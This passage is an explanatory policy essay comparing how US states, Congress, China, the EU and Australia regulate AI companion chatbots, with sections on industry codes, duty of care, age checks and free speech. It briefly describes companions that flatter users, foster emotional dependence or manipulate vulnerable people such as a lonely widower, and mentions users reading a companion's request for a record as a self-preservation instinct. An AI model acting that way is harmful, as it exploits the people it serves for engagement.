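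Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The ban on personal opinions, for instance, might cover a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old which of two poems it prefers. A general assistant that remembered a pupil's dyslexia from the previous week might also break the memory rule, even though remembering it would make the assistant a better tutor. California's rule on flattery covers only praise that is excessive for the context, while New York's has no such limit.

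### What the twelve states require

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Ten also gave minors extra protection. New York has since added such protection through S9051B, so Rhode Island is the only one of the twelve without it.

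The laws differ in which products they cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools and other chatbots with narrow functions.

Most of the laws protect minors only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user could reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut prohibits a provider from offering a companion to minors at all if the provider could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

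Crisis protocols differ mainly in what happens after the first referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require providers to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires them to use clinical best practice in deciding what to do. Hawaii's law and SB 243 both require "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, although Tobey and colleagues single out Hawaii for this. Some states extend the protocol to eating disorders or threats of violence against others.

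Several states also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and at least eight have separate laws about chatbots that offer mental health care. Colorado also bans chatbots from posing as dietitians or lawyers. These laws matter for companions because a user who starts by asking for company may end up asking for treatment. SB 1119 addresses this by requiring reasonable measures to stop a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the companion is a regulated medical device.

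Words such as "reasonable" leave a lot to regulators and courts. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for judging whether a provider had taken "reasonable measures" to prevent replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. The office would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked, and whether the provider had tested and monitored its product, fixed problems and kept records. The public had until 26 October to comment. No other state had comparable guidance, so courts elsewhere may look to Colorado's.

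### Who can enforce the laws

Summaries of these laws can be wrong about enforcement because bills change before they pass. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes an early version of New York's S9051 that would have let individuals sue. The final text lets only the attorney general sue.

| Law | In force | Who can enforce it | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
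| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Attorney general and certain other public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| California, SB 1119 | As above | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual damages |
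| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and surrender of profits |

SB 243 gives people a right to sue but names no public enforcer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right attracted attention because it could lead to large damages claims. SB 1119 restricts private claims more. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can sue over violations of the main safeguards for children but not over a missed audit.

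Neither New York statute gives families a right to sue, so they must rely on other laws or hope the attorney general takes up the case. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could matter more than the fine to a company with a valuable model.

### Congress

No federal bill on AI companions had passed both chambers of Congress by early August 2026. The strictest bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to verify users' ages. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published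 by Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and the law firm Covington described it as awaiting consideration by the full Senate.

Other senators proposed less drastic measures. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill to require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

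The House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June. The package omitted the duty of care that senators considered essential, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in early August, some of them about chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless". In late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

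Federal regulators had done little more. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the safety of their AI companions. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### China and the European Union

China's measures treat emotional dependence as a problem at every age. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

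*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out the duties article by article. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that users become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers must also be able to warn users about overreliance and guide them on emotional boundaries. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation.

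China's rules for AI companion services require a reminder about time for every user after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules requires a separate, prominent warning for those users that the content comes from an AI.

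Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. If a user of any age appears to be at immediate risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The measures also encourage companies to develop companions for older people (Article 6), but require them to give older users guidance and clear warnings about risks (Article 15).

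China also regulates companions before they reach users. Providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a service or add companion features, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check an app's filings before listing it. From July 2027, California will also require a risk assessment before release, but providers won't have to submit it to the state for review.

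The Chinese fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a violation that harms someone's life or health. That is little more than New York's maximum for a single violation. Officials can also order a company to suspend the service, which is a greater threat to it than the fines.

Protecting adults from dependence is a reasonable aim, but a rule against it is harder to enforce than a duty to display a hotline number. A regulator would have to distinguish a companion that made someone dependent from one that comforted a person who was already lonely, and studies of Replika users have not separated the two cases. Just Security also points out that the safety assessment does not score dependence as a separate category.

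The European Union's AI Act has a much simpler disclosure duty. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It does not require a reminder every three hours or a crisis protocol. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty and a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act separately prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, a much higher threshold than encouraging dependence.

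### When a general chatbot becomes a partner

Suppose a 30-year-old woman uses a general-purpose chatbot as her partner. The provider sells it as an assistant for work and study. The chatbot remembers their conversations and, at her request, tells her that it loves her. Whether the law treats it as a companion depends on where she lives.

The chatbot would probably count as a companion in California. SB 243 covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends on what the system can do, so the chatbot would qualify even if this woman used it only for spreadsheets. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general chatbots. Crowell warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might also cover "study buddy" bots and banking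 bots that offer emotional encouragement. But the law would do little for this woman because she is an adult who knows she is talking to an AI. The provider would have to maintain a crisis protocol but would not have to send her a reminder every three hours.

New York's 2025 law is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. If her chatbot never asks about her feelings unless she raises them, it falls outside the law, however attached she is. The provider could also rely on an exemption for systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

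The definition in S9051B is broad enough to remove most of that doubt. It covers any generative AI with a natural language interface that gives continuing, adaptive responses, and exempts work tools only if they can't respond on other subjects. From January 2027, her chatbot can tell her it loves her only if the provider has checked that she is an adult. If she refuses to prove her age, the provider must disregard her statement that she is 30 and keep the chatbot from responding romantically.

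China exempts work assistants and question-answering tools only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Her conversations do, but most other people's conversations with the same chatbot may not, and the measures don't make clear whose use counts. China's largest AI companies responded by removing custom personas and keeping their general assistants. Companies can easily apply that distinction, but it could leave people like this woman outside the protections. The EU's disclosure duty avoids the problem because it applies to any AI meant to interact directly with people, whatever they use it for.

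Broad definitions protect more people but place duties on many products that few would call companions. A provider can escape a narrow definition by changing its marketing or one feature. Broad definitions seem better suited to duties that barely affect ordinary users, such as crisis referrals, than to a ban on personal opinions.

### Whether the statutes will age

Critics object that statutes can't keep up with AI. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills are out of date from the start because they copy ineffective social media rules, including age verification and blanket bans. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls,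 industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

The charge of copying is partly fair, since California and New York both borrow age-checking methods from their social media laws. But their rules on simulated romance, claims of consciousness and memory of personal conversations address chatbot behavior. The parental controls Ambrose prefers are also a large part of SB 1119, which requires providers to test whether children and parents can find and use them.

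Legislatures have several ways to keep these laws current for longer. California defines companions by what they can do, so a new kind of model may fall under the law without an amendment. It also requires a risk assessment each time a provider releases a new or substantially modified companion. New York's attorney general can bar more features by regulation, and Colorado can revise its guidance as testing methods improve.

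These devices make the law less clear. A capability test and a word such as "reasonable" can still apply when the technology changes because they are general, but a small company may have to pay a lawyer to learn what they mean. In the debate over SB 1119, the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Fixed numbers are easier to follow but more likely to look arbitrary. A reminder every three hours suits long sessions, but would miss someone who sends a companion short messages all day.

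Legislatures have also been willing to revise their laws quickly. The law that replaced SB 243's protections for minors was signed only eleven months after SB 243 itself. New York added its twelve bans less than a year after its first notice requirement took effect. This pace leaves little time to learn whether the first version worked. Providers also had only about two months to prepare between the signing of S9051B and its start date.

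## The case for industry codes backed by a regulator

Australia gave providers six months to prepare for rules that their own industry had drafted, about three times as long as New York allowed for its second chatbot law. Supporters of this approach, called co-regulation, hope it will combine the strengths of norms and law. Companies know better than legislators what their software can do, and may be more willing to follow a standard they helped to write. But they can abandon a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive, so the regulator makes it binding.

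### How Australia wrote its codes

The process began in July 2024, when the regulator, eSafety, directed the online industry to develop stronger protections for children, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The industry group DIGI led the drafting of the code on AI, according to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. eSafety objected that the drafts did not deal with companion features inside messaging and social media services. Industry returned final drafts in July 2025, and eSafety registered six codes on 9 September after deciding that they gave the community appropriate safeguards. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the codes as drafted "by industry, for industry". The social media code now requires a risk assessment for companion features, according to eSafety's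 *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026). All six codes have applied since 9 March 2026.

### One provider under the code

Suppose a small company offers Australians an app with romantic AI characters. The relevant code is eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers a wide range of websites and apps. Its rules for generative AI apply if the app can produce any of five restricted kinds of material: pornography, high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, or instructions for violence. They don't apply if the app's controls make the risk of producing such content immaterial.

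The company must separately assess how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material. It must document its method, use people with relevant expertise, and consider factors such as how many children use the app each month and how the product may change. A high risk puts the app in Tier 1 for that kind of material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3.

Suppose the company finds a high risk of sexually explicit material and a moderate risk of self-harm material. For the sexual material, it must establish users' ages and keep children from accessing it, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It can do this when a user logs in or asks for the material. For self-harm material, the company can use the same age check or block the material for everyone. If it blocks the material, it must test its model regularly and promptly correct any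 weaknesses it finds. It could also filter sexual material for everyone to lower its risk rating, but adult users would lose something they may be paying for.

Many companion apps run on another company's model, which the app's provider can't fully control. The code allows for this and directs such providers to rely on whatever other safeguards they have. But it classifies services that supply trained models to businesses as low risk without requiring a risk assessment. The company best placed to change the model may therefore have the lightest duties.

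Because the app is in Tier 1 for one kind of material, the company must also put reporting tools inside the app, employ or have access to safety staff, and refer complaints about serious breaches to eSafety if it can't resolve them. Before any change that would significantly increase the risk to children, it must consider which features could reduce that risk. eSafety can demand a report on all this, with the risk assessment attached, and the company has two months to reply. eSafety can't make its first demand before March 2027 and can make only one in any 12 months.

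A company can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply with a code, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. A company that broke the code but then obeyed the direction would avoid that penalty.

Many companies were slow to prepare. A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance, and 11 filtered restricted material for everyone or planned to block Australians. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps. Among the companion chatbots, three-quarters had no working or planned filter or age check, and a sixth had not published an email address for reporting breaches. Some may have complied by the deadline, but industry's role in drafting the code had clearly not led every company to prepare. DIGI's head of policy said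 that eSafety was trying to notify chatbot services about the new rules.

### App stores, search engines and model repositories

A fine may not deter a company with no staff or assets in Australia, so the codes also place duties on the companies that connect providers with users. App stores must ensure that apps have appropriate age ratings and take steps to stop people under 18 from downloading those rated R18+. Search engines must blur pornography and high-impact violence by default for anyone who isn't logged in, and put a support service first in the results for searches about suicide. eSafety told Reuters that it might also act through search engines and app stores against AI services that failed to check ages.

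Model repositories are websites where people upload AI models for others to use. Anyone with the necessary skill can build a companion from such a model. The code requires repositories to tell customers to obey Australian content law, give the public a way to report those who don't, and act against them, for example by suspending their accounts. Repositories don't have to assess the risk of each model.

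*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) recommends that other countries copy this use of repositories, because it affects both the people who upload models and the developers who build on them. But after a repository removes a model, anyone who has already downloaded it can still use it to run a companion on a home computer, and an app store can't stop anyone from opening a companion's website.

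### Locks and blocks, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues sort restraints on AI companions into three classes. "Locks and blocks" keep out some users or block some material. Relational measures address unhealthy relationships with chatbots, such as growing dependence. Accountability measures require providers to explain their conduct to someone who can act on the answer. The table applies these classes to the four regimes that Fraser and colleagues compared.

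| Regime | Locks and blocks | Relational measures | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's code | Age checks or filters, depending on risk | Almost none | Risk assessments, complaints, safety staff, reports on request |
| New York's 2025 law | Crisis referrals | Regular notices that the companion is an AI | Attorney general can sue |
| California's SB 243 | Crisis referrals, limits on sexual material for minors | Notices, with regular reminders for minors | Injured people can sue, annual data on crisis referrals |
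| OpenAI's policies | Age prediction, different behaviour for minors | Responses to emotional reliance, less emotive models for users in severe distress | No outside enforcement |

Fraser and colleagues state that victims can sue under both American laws, but New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. They judge Australia's approach the most balanced because it combines industry's knowledge with enforceable penalties. Ciriello discloses an honorary advisory role with eSafety, which is a reason to examine that judgment closely.

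A companion could tell a 13-year-old every night that it loves her and can't bear to be without her without breaching Australia's code, as long as nothing sexual or violent appeared and nothing encouraged self-harm. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss the problem, because dependence develops over months of conversation. Fraser and colleagues suggest that eSafety could use its guidance on risk assessments to make providers consider such relationships. OpenAI's policies go furthest on this point, but no regulator can enforce them.

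Fraser and colleagues conclude that good regulation needs all three classes of measure. California has since come close to this for children with SB 1119, which combines age checks with limits on 14 kinds of behaviour, risk assessments and independent audits. This weakens the argument for co-regulation specifically, since an ordinary statute can contain all three classes.

### What a general duty of care would add

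Fraser and colleagues argue that even all three together would leave providers with a great deal of power over people who depend on their products. Several branches of law already impose obligations on those who benefit from other people's reliance. Fraser and colleagues would extend this principle to AI companions through a general duty of care that also requires providers to act in users' best interests.

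A provider might notice that a widower talks longest on nights when he has been drinking, and schedule messages for those nights. The lists of banned behaviour in California and New York wouldn't protect him, because he is an adult. Even a list for adults might omit this practice, since few legislators would think of it. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether the provider should have foreseen the harm and what it could reasonably have done to prevent it. A court could ask the same about a provider that withdrew a companion overnight without warning.

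The drawback is that the provider can't look up whether a message at midnight is lawful, and may find out only after someone has been hurt. A cautious company might respond by ending every conversation about grief, including those that help. The promise to act in users' best interests is especially hard to define, because taken literally it could oblige a company to advise a paying customer to cancel.

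A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, but if following the guidance is always enough to meet the duty, the duty becomes another list of rules. Fraser and colleagues say this happened in the United Kingdom, where companies that follow fairly specific rules gain protection from liability. They want industry and regulators to write guidance together, but without making compliance a guaranteed defense. Courts could treat compliance as strong evidence that a company had been careful, and still find against a company that followed every instruction while knowing that its users were being harmed.

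Australia is about to test part of this idea. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed a law creating a "digital duty of care", with fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). People who believe an online service has harmed them will also be able to sue for compensation. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law exempts low-risk small businesses, and that the communications minister gave a café's website as an example. A small companion app couldn't count on being exempt.

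The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft from September, would require companies to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. That standard depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the company knew or should have known, which remedies were available, and whether their cost or effect on privacy would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Companies would have to assess their risks at least once a year and before any change that could create new ones.

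The draft limits this duty by defining a safe environment mainly through lists of harmful material. It protects everyone from material that encourages suicide, among other things, and children from a longer list. In October the House of Representatives added chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The amendment doesn't stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes. It would cover the 13-year-old if her companion was replacing her friends. The draft doesn't mention dependence among adults, so the widower would probably be unprotected unless the minister used a power to add to the list.

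The opposition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, said the law relied on "undefined concepts of harm". Her party also objected in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that the draft gave the minister too much power over lawful speech. A list that the minister can extend eases the first complaint by making the duty more definite, but adds to the second by giving the minister more power. The law firm Mallesons warned in *Digital duty of care* (2026) that such a broad duty might discourage free expression. According to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, eSafety rejected such warnings, arguing that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. That gives companies a reason not to remove more content than they must, although the threat of a fine of 5% of revenue encourages them to remove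 more.

The new duty takes effect in a year and replaces the industry codes, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). On that timetable, eSafety can demand at most one report from each provider before the codes lapse. The government made the change because a review found that the online safety framework had not kept pace with the internet, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). That finding concerned the whole framework, so it is weak evidence of whether the companion rules were working.

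### Whether industry captures its regulator

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that co-regulation may increase this risk, because officials and companies work together closely for years. Officials may also depend on industry to tell them what is feasible. A critic could point to signs of capture in the Australian code. It lets companies rate their own risk, and several duties apply only where they are "reasonably practicable". It also restricts sexual and violent material but not the displays of affection that keep users subscribing.

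Supporters can reply that eSafety pushed back by making industry address companion features on social media before it registered the codes, and that it can demand each company's risk assessment. Capture is also possible without co-regulation, since companies lobby legislatures too. The gap on dependence need not be a sign of capture either, because eSafety's codes cover material unsuitable for children and were never meant to regulate relationships.

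The reply shows that eSafety had some independence, but it doesn't show that the final code was strict enough. A better test will be whether eSafety orders a large company to do something expensive. Publishing the risk assessments, with trade secrets removed, would let outsiders judge whether companies had rated their own risk too low.

### How laws change norms, and how norms defeat laws

A law can influence people even if no official ever checks on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argued that laws can shift social norms by expressing what is acceptable. Richard McAdams, in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), proposed an explanation. People want approval but often misjudge what others approve of. Elected legislators have reason to follow public opinion, so a new law is evidence of what the public thinks and can change what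 Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

When New York's Assembly voted unanimously to restrict chatbots for children, a mother who had worried she was overreacting could infer that many others shared her concern. A technical code gives a much weaker signal, because industry wrote it and few parents will read it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, probably reached more parents in October when he said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" to parliament. But a child who has such a friend might keep quiet about it after hearing him.

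Norms can also undermine a law. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson built an economic model in which a law limits some behaviour and enforcement depends partly on people reporting one another. Each person chooses how to behave and then meets a partner, and both do better if their behaviour is similar. Someone who obeys the law gains by reporting a partner who breaks it, because enforcement brings the partner's behaviour down to the legal limit. If the limit is far stricter than common practice, many people break it and few remain who would report them, so the risk of getting caught falls and still more people break the law. Acemoglu and Jackson found that tightening a law gradually can work better. Kahan also advised this, though he was concerned about officials being reluctant to enforce a law rather than witnesses being reluctant to report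 violations.

Australia has moved in steps of this kind, from expectations it could not enforce, to codes on sexual and self-harm material, to a duty that also covers children's dependence. Harm is still hard to detect because the user is the only person in a conversation with an AI companion, and a 15-year-old who loves a character is unlikely to report the company that provides it. The code's complaint tools will therefore miss many of the most important harms. The September draft of the new law would partly remedy this by allowing eSafety and approved researchers to pose as users and test the services themselves.

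## The case against restraining adult users by either means

Some adults don't think their families or the state should decide whom or what they may love, and they would be glad that regulators find conversations with AI companions hard to monitor. Civil-liberties groups support them on grounds of free speech and privacy, and some therapists worry that restrictions would remove a source of comfort without replacing it.

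### The freedom to choose an attachment

Adults are free to form attachments that other people consider foolish. A woman can stay with a husband her friends dislike, or give up her career to join a religious order, without having to prove that it is good for her. The argument is that she shouldn't have to justify spending an evening with a chatbot rather than alone either. Evidence about the average user can't determine what is good for her, because she knows things about her own life that no survey measures. The evidence is also too weak to override her judgement, since neither the trial of Replika nor the study of Reddit posts established that companions make adults lonelier.

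The same argument applies to stigma. Disapproval hurts lonely people the most, because someone with only one friend is left with none if that friend disapproves of their AI companion and leaves. People also can't appeal against ridicule the way they can challenge a bad law in court.

Amy Sutton, a therapist interviewed for TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, said that AI "fills a vital gap" for people whom human relationships have repeatedly failed or who can't get suitable services. She warned that banning apps that relieve loneliness might only push the problem elsewhere. But she wants more regulation, because companies design most of these tools to keep users coming back.

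### What adults with AI companions say

For *Large Language Lovers*, researchers at the University of Toronto collected evidence between October and December 2025. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. They also surveyed people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months, and interviewed 13 of them at length. The survey drew 502 responses, but only 43 remained after they removed spam and poor-quality answers. Eleven of the interviewees were women, and seven were aged 35 to 44.

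None of the interviewees had set out to find a romantic partner. Three had started with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with writing or role-play. Six said AI met emotional needs that their social circles did not, and five valued not being judged. One participant knew that "he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and didn't mind. The autonomy argument is most convincing for someone like this, who understands what the companion is and wants it anyway. Others were less clear about what they were dealing with, and some took a companion's request for a written record of the relationship as a sign of a self-preservation instinct.

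Participants disagreed about how far they should control their companions. Some wrote instructions specifying a personality, while others asked the companion to choose its own name out of respect for its agency. They generally blamed the company rather than the companion for unwelcome changes. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, survey respondents described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized". Model changes and ways of coping with them took up a third of the forum's discussion. Three interviewees believed the new safety restrictions existed mainly to protect companies from liability.

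Survey respondents ranked themselves as the strongest influence on their relationships with AI companions, followed by the companion, the AI company, their online community and, last, their social circle. AI companies already restrict these adults in ways that neither their neighbours nor their legislators chose. Some users respond by recreating the companion on another company's model, and several praised Grok for having fewer restrictions. A rule that only careful companies obey could therefore send their users to less careful ones.

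The researchers recruited mainly through communities devoted to AI relationships, and asked moderators from those communities to approve the survey questions. People who quit after two weeks, or came to regret the relationship, would rarely appear in such a sample. The study is good evidence that some adults value their companions, and of why they do, but it can't show what share of users benefit.

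### Older and disabled adults

For a widower of 80 who can't leave home without help and has trouble hearing on the telephone, an AI companion he can type to might be the only company on most days. The common argument that companions displace human contact barely applies to him, because he has so little of it. Telling him to make friends would not help, and his children's disapproval might lead him to give up the companion without leading them to visit more often.

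The interviews offer some support for this argument as it applies to disabled people. Eight of the 13 interviewees volunteered that they had autism or ADHD, and described this as a key reason the relationship worked for them. Three said that AI had helped them understand their condition. Six mentioned past trauma, including bereavement and complex post-traumatic stress disorder. At least one interviewee was 65 or older, but the sample is too small and too young to show much about older people.

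A person with no alternative to an AI companion has the most to lose if the provider raises its price or exploits the attachment. A council may also find it easier to cut a widower's home visits if it hears that he gets on well with his companion. These dangers are reasons to regulate the provider and fund the visits, but not to take away the companion.

### How rules for children reach adults

A provider can't treat children differently until it knows which users are children, so S9051B, New York's second chatbot law, also restricts what adults can use until they pass an age check. Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that every user gets the child's version until proven an adult. The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that the statute refers to "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, but effectively requires providers to check everyone who wants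 the restricted features.

The child's version of a chatbot could be much worse for an adult than the full version. Someone managing depression might want the chatbot to remember a bad night from the week before, but would have to pass an age check to get that feature.

Many adults have reasons to refuse age checks. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) points out that age-verification services have already leaked thousands of people's private information, and warns that linking online activity to government identification encourages self-censorship. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, adds that millions of Americans have no current government identification or account at a major bank. EFF was objecting to the GUARD Act, the federal bill to keep minors off AI companions, after its sponsors had narrowed it. The revised bill still ties age checks to a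 person's real identity, for example through financial records, and raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Smaller developers might respond by shutting out young users or disabling conversational features.

Companies have already withdrawn from whole states over age-check rules, cutting off adults along with children. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media in August 2025, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block every internet address in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025).

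The privacy objection is weaker against New York's law than against the GUARD Act, because New York limits what data a provider can demand and keep. But users must still trust the company to delete that data, and they may tell it far more once the relationship begins.

### The First Amendment

In *Same old playbook, new target*, the American free-speech group FIRE objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that a chatbot has no rights of its own but its developer and users do. The developer makes expressive choices in designing the chatbot, and users choose words to convey ideas or ask for information. Users also have an interest in receiving the reply.

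American courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it serves a compelling public interest by narrow means. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, argues that bans on AI companions for minors are such laws because the government fears that the messages are "too intimate, too manipulative, or too persuasive". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* quotes him to argue against the federal bill.

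The leading ruling on chatbots partly supports each side. It came in May 2025 in the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The decision let the case proceed without settling the constitutional question.

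No court appears to have ruled yet on a companion chatbot law, so the closest guide is litigation over social media, much of it brought by NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about their health effects (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice sued New York over similar warning labels on 13 November 2026 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

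Lawyers expected California's companion law, SB 243, to face the same objection. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* explains that a challenge would depend partly on whether the required notices are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial". A notice that the user is talking to an AI should pass that test more easily than a disputed health warning. Advice to take a break, which SB 243 requires for minors, is less clearly factual.

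Restrictions on what a companion may say are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that in December 2025 Judge Timothy Brooks blocked an Arkansas law on harmful features of social media, reasoning that the law was content-based because it barred promoting only "certain types of content." But Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that a federal appeals court in California found NetChoice had not shown that algorithmic feeds were protected expression. A ban on declarations of love looks more like the Arkansas law, while limits on notifications or session length look more like rules about feeds.

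The objectors have been losing court cases over age checks. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, and a year later an appeals court ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its social media law for minors. Techdirt, a technology site, attributed the Ohio ruling to moral panic. In November 2026 NetChoice sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). S9051B borrows its age-checking framework from that Act, so this case could matter more to adults who use AI companions than the case about warning labels.

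### Where flattery begins

New York's ban on flattery is hard for a company to program because the law does not define how much praise is too much. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would be illegal. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text omits that condition.

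A truth test would allow deserved compliments, but somebody would have to judge whether a user's poem was good. A limit on the number of compliments would miss a single disastrous one, such as praise for a plan to stop taking medication. The draft's safety test was better because it identified the harm, though a company would still have had to recognise the danger from the conversation.

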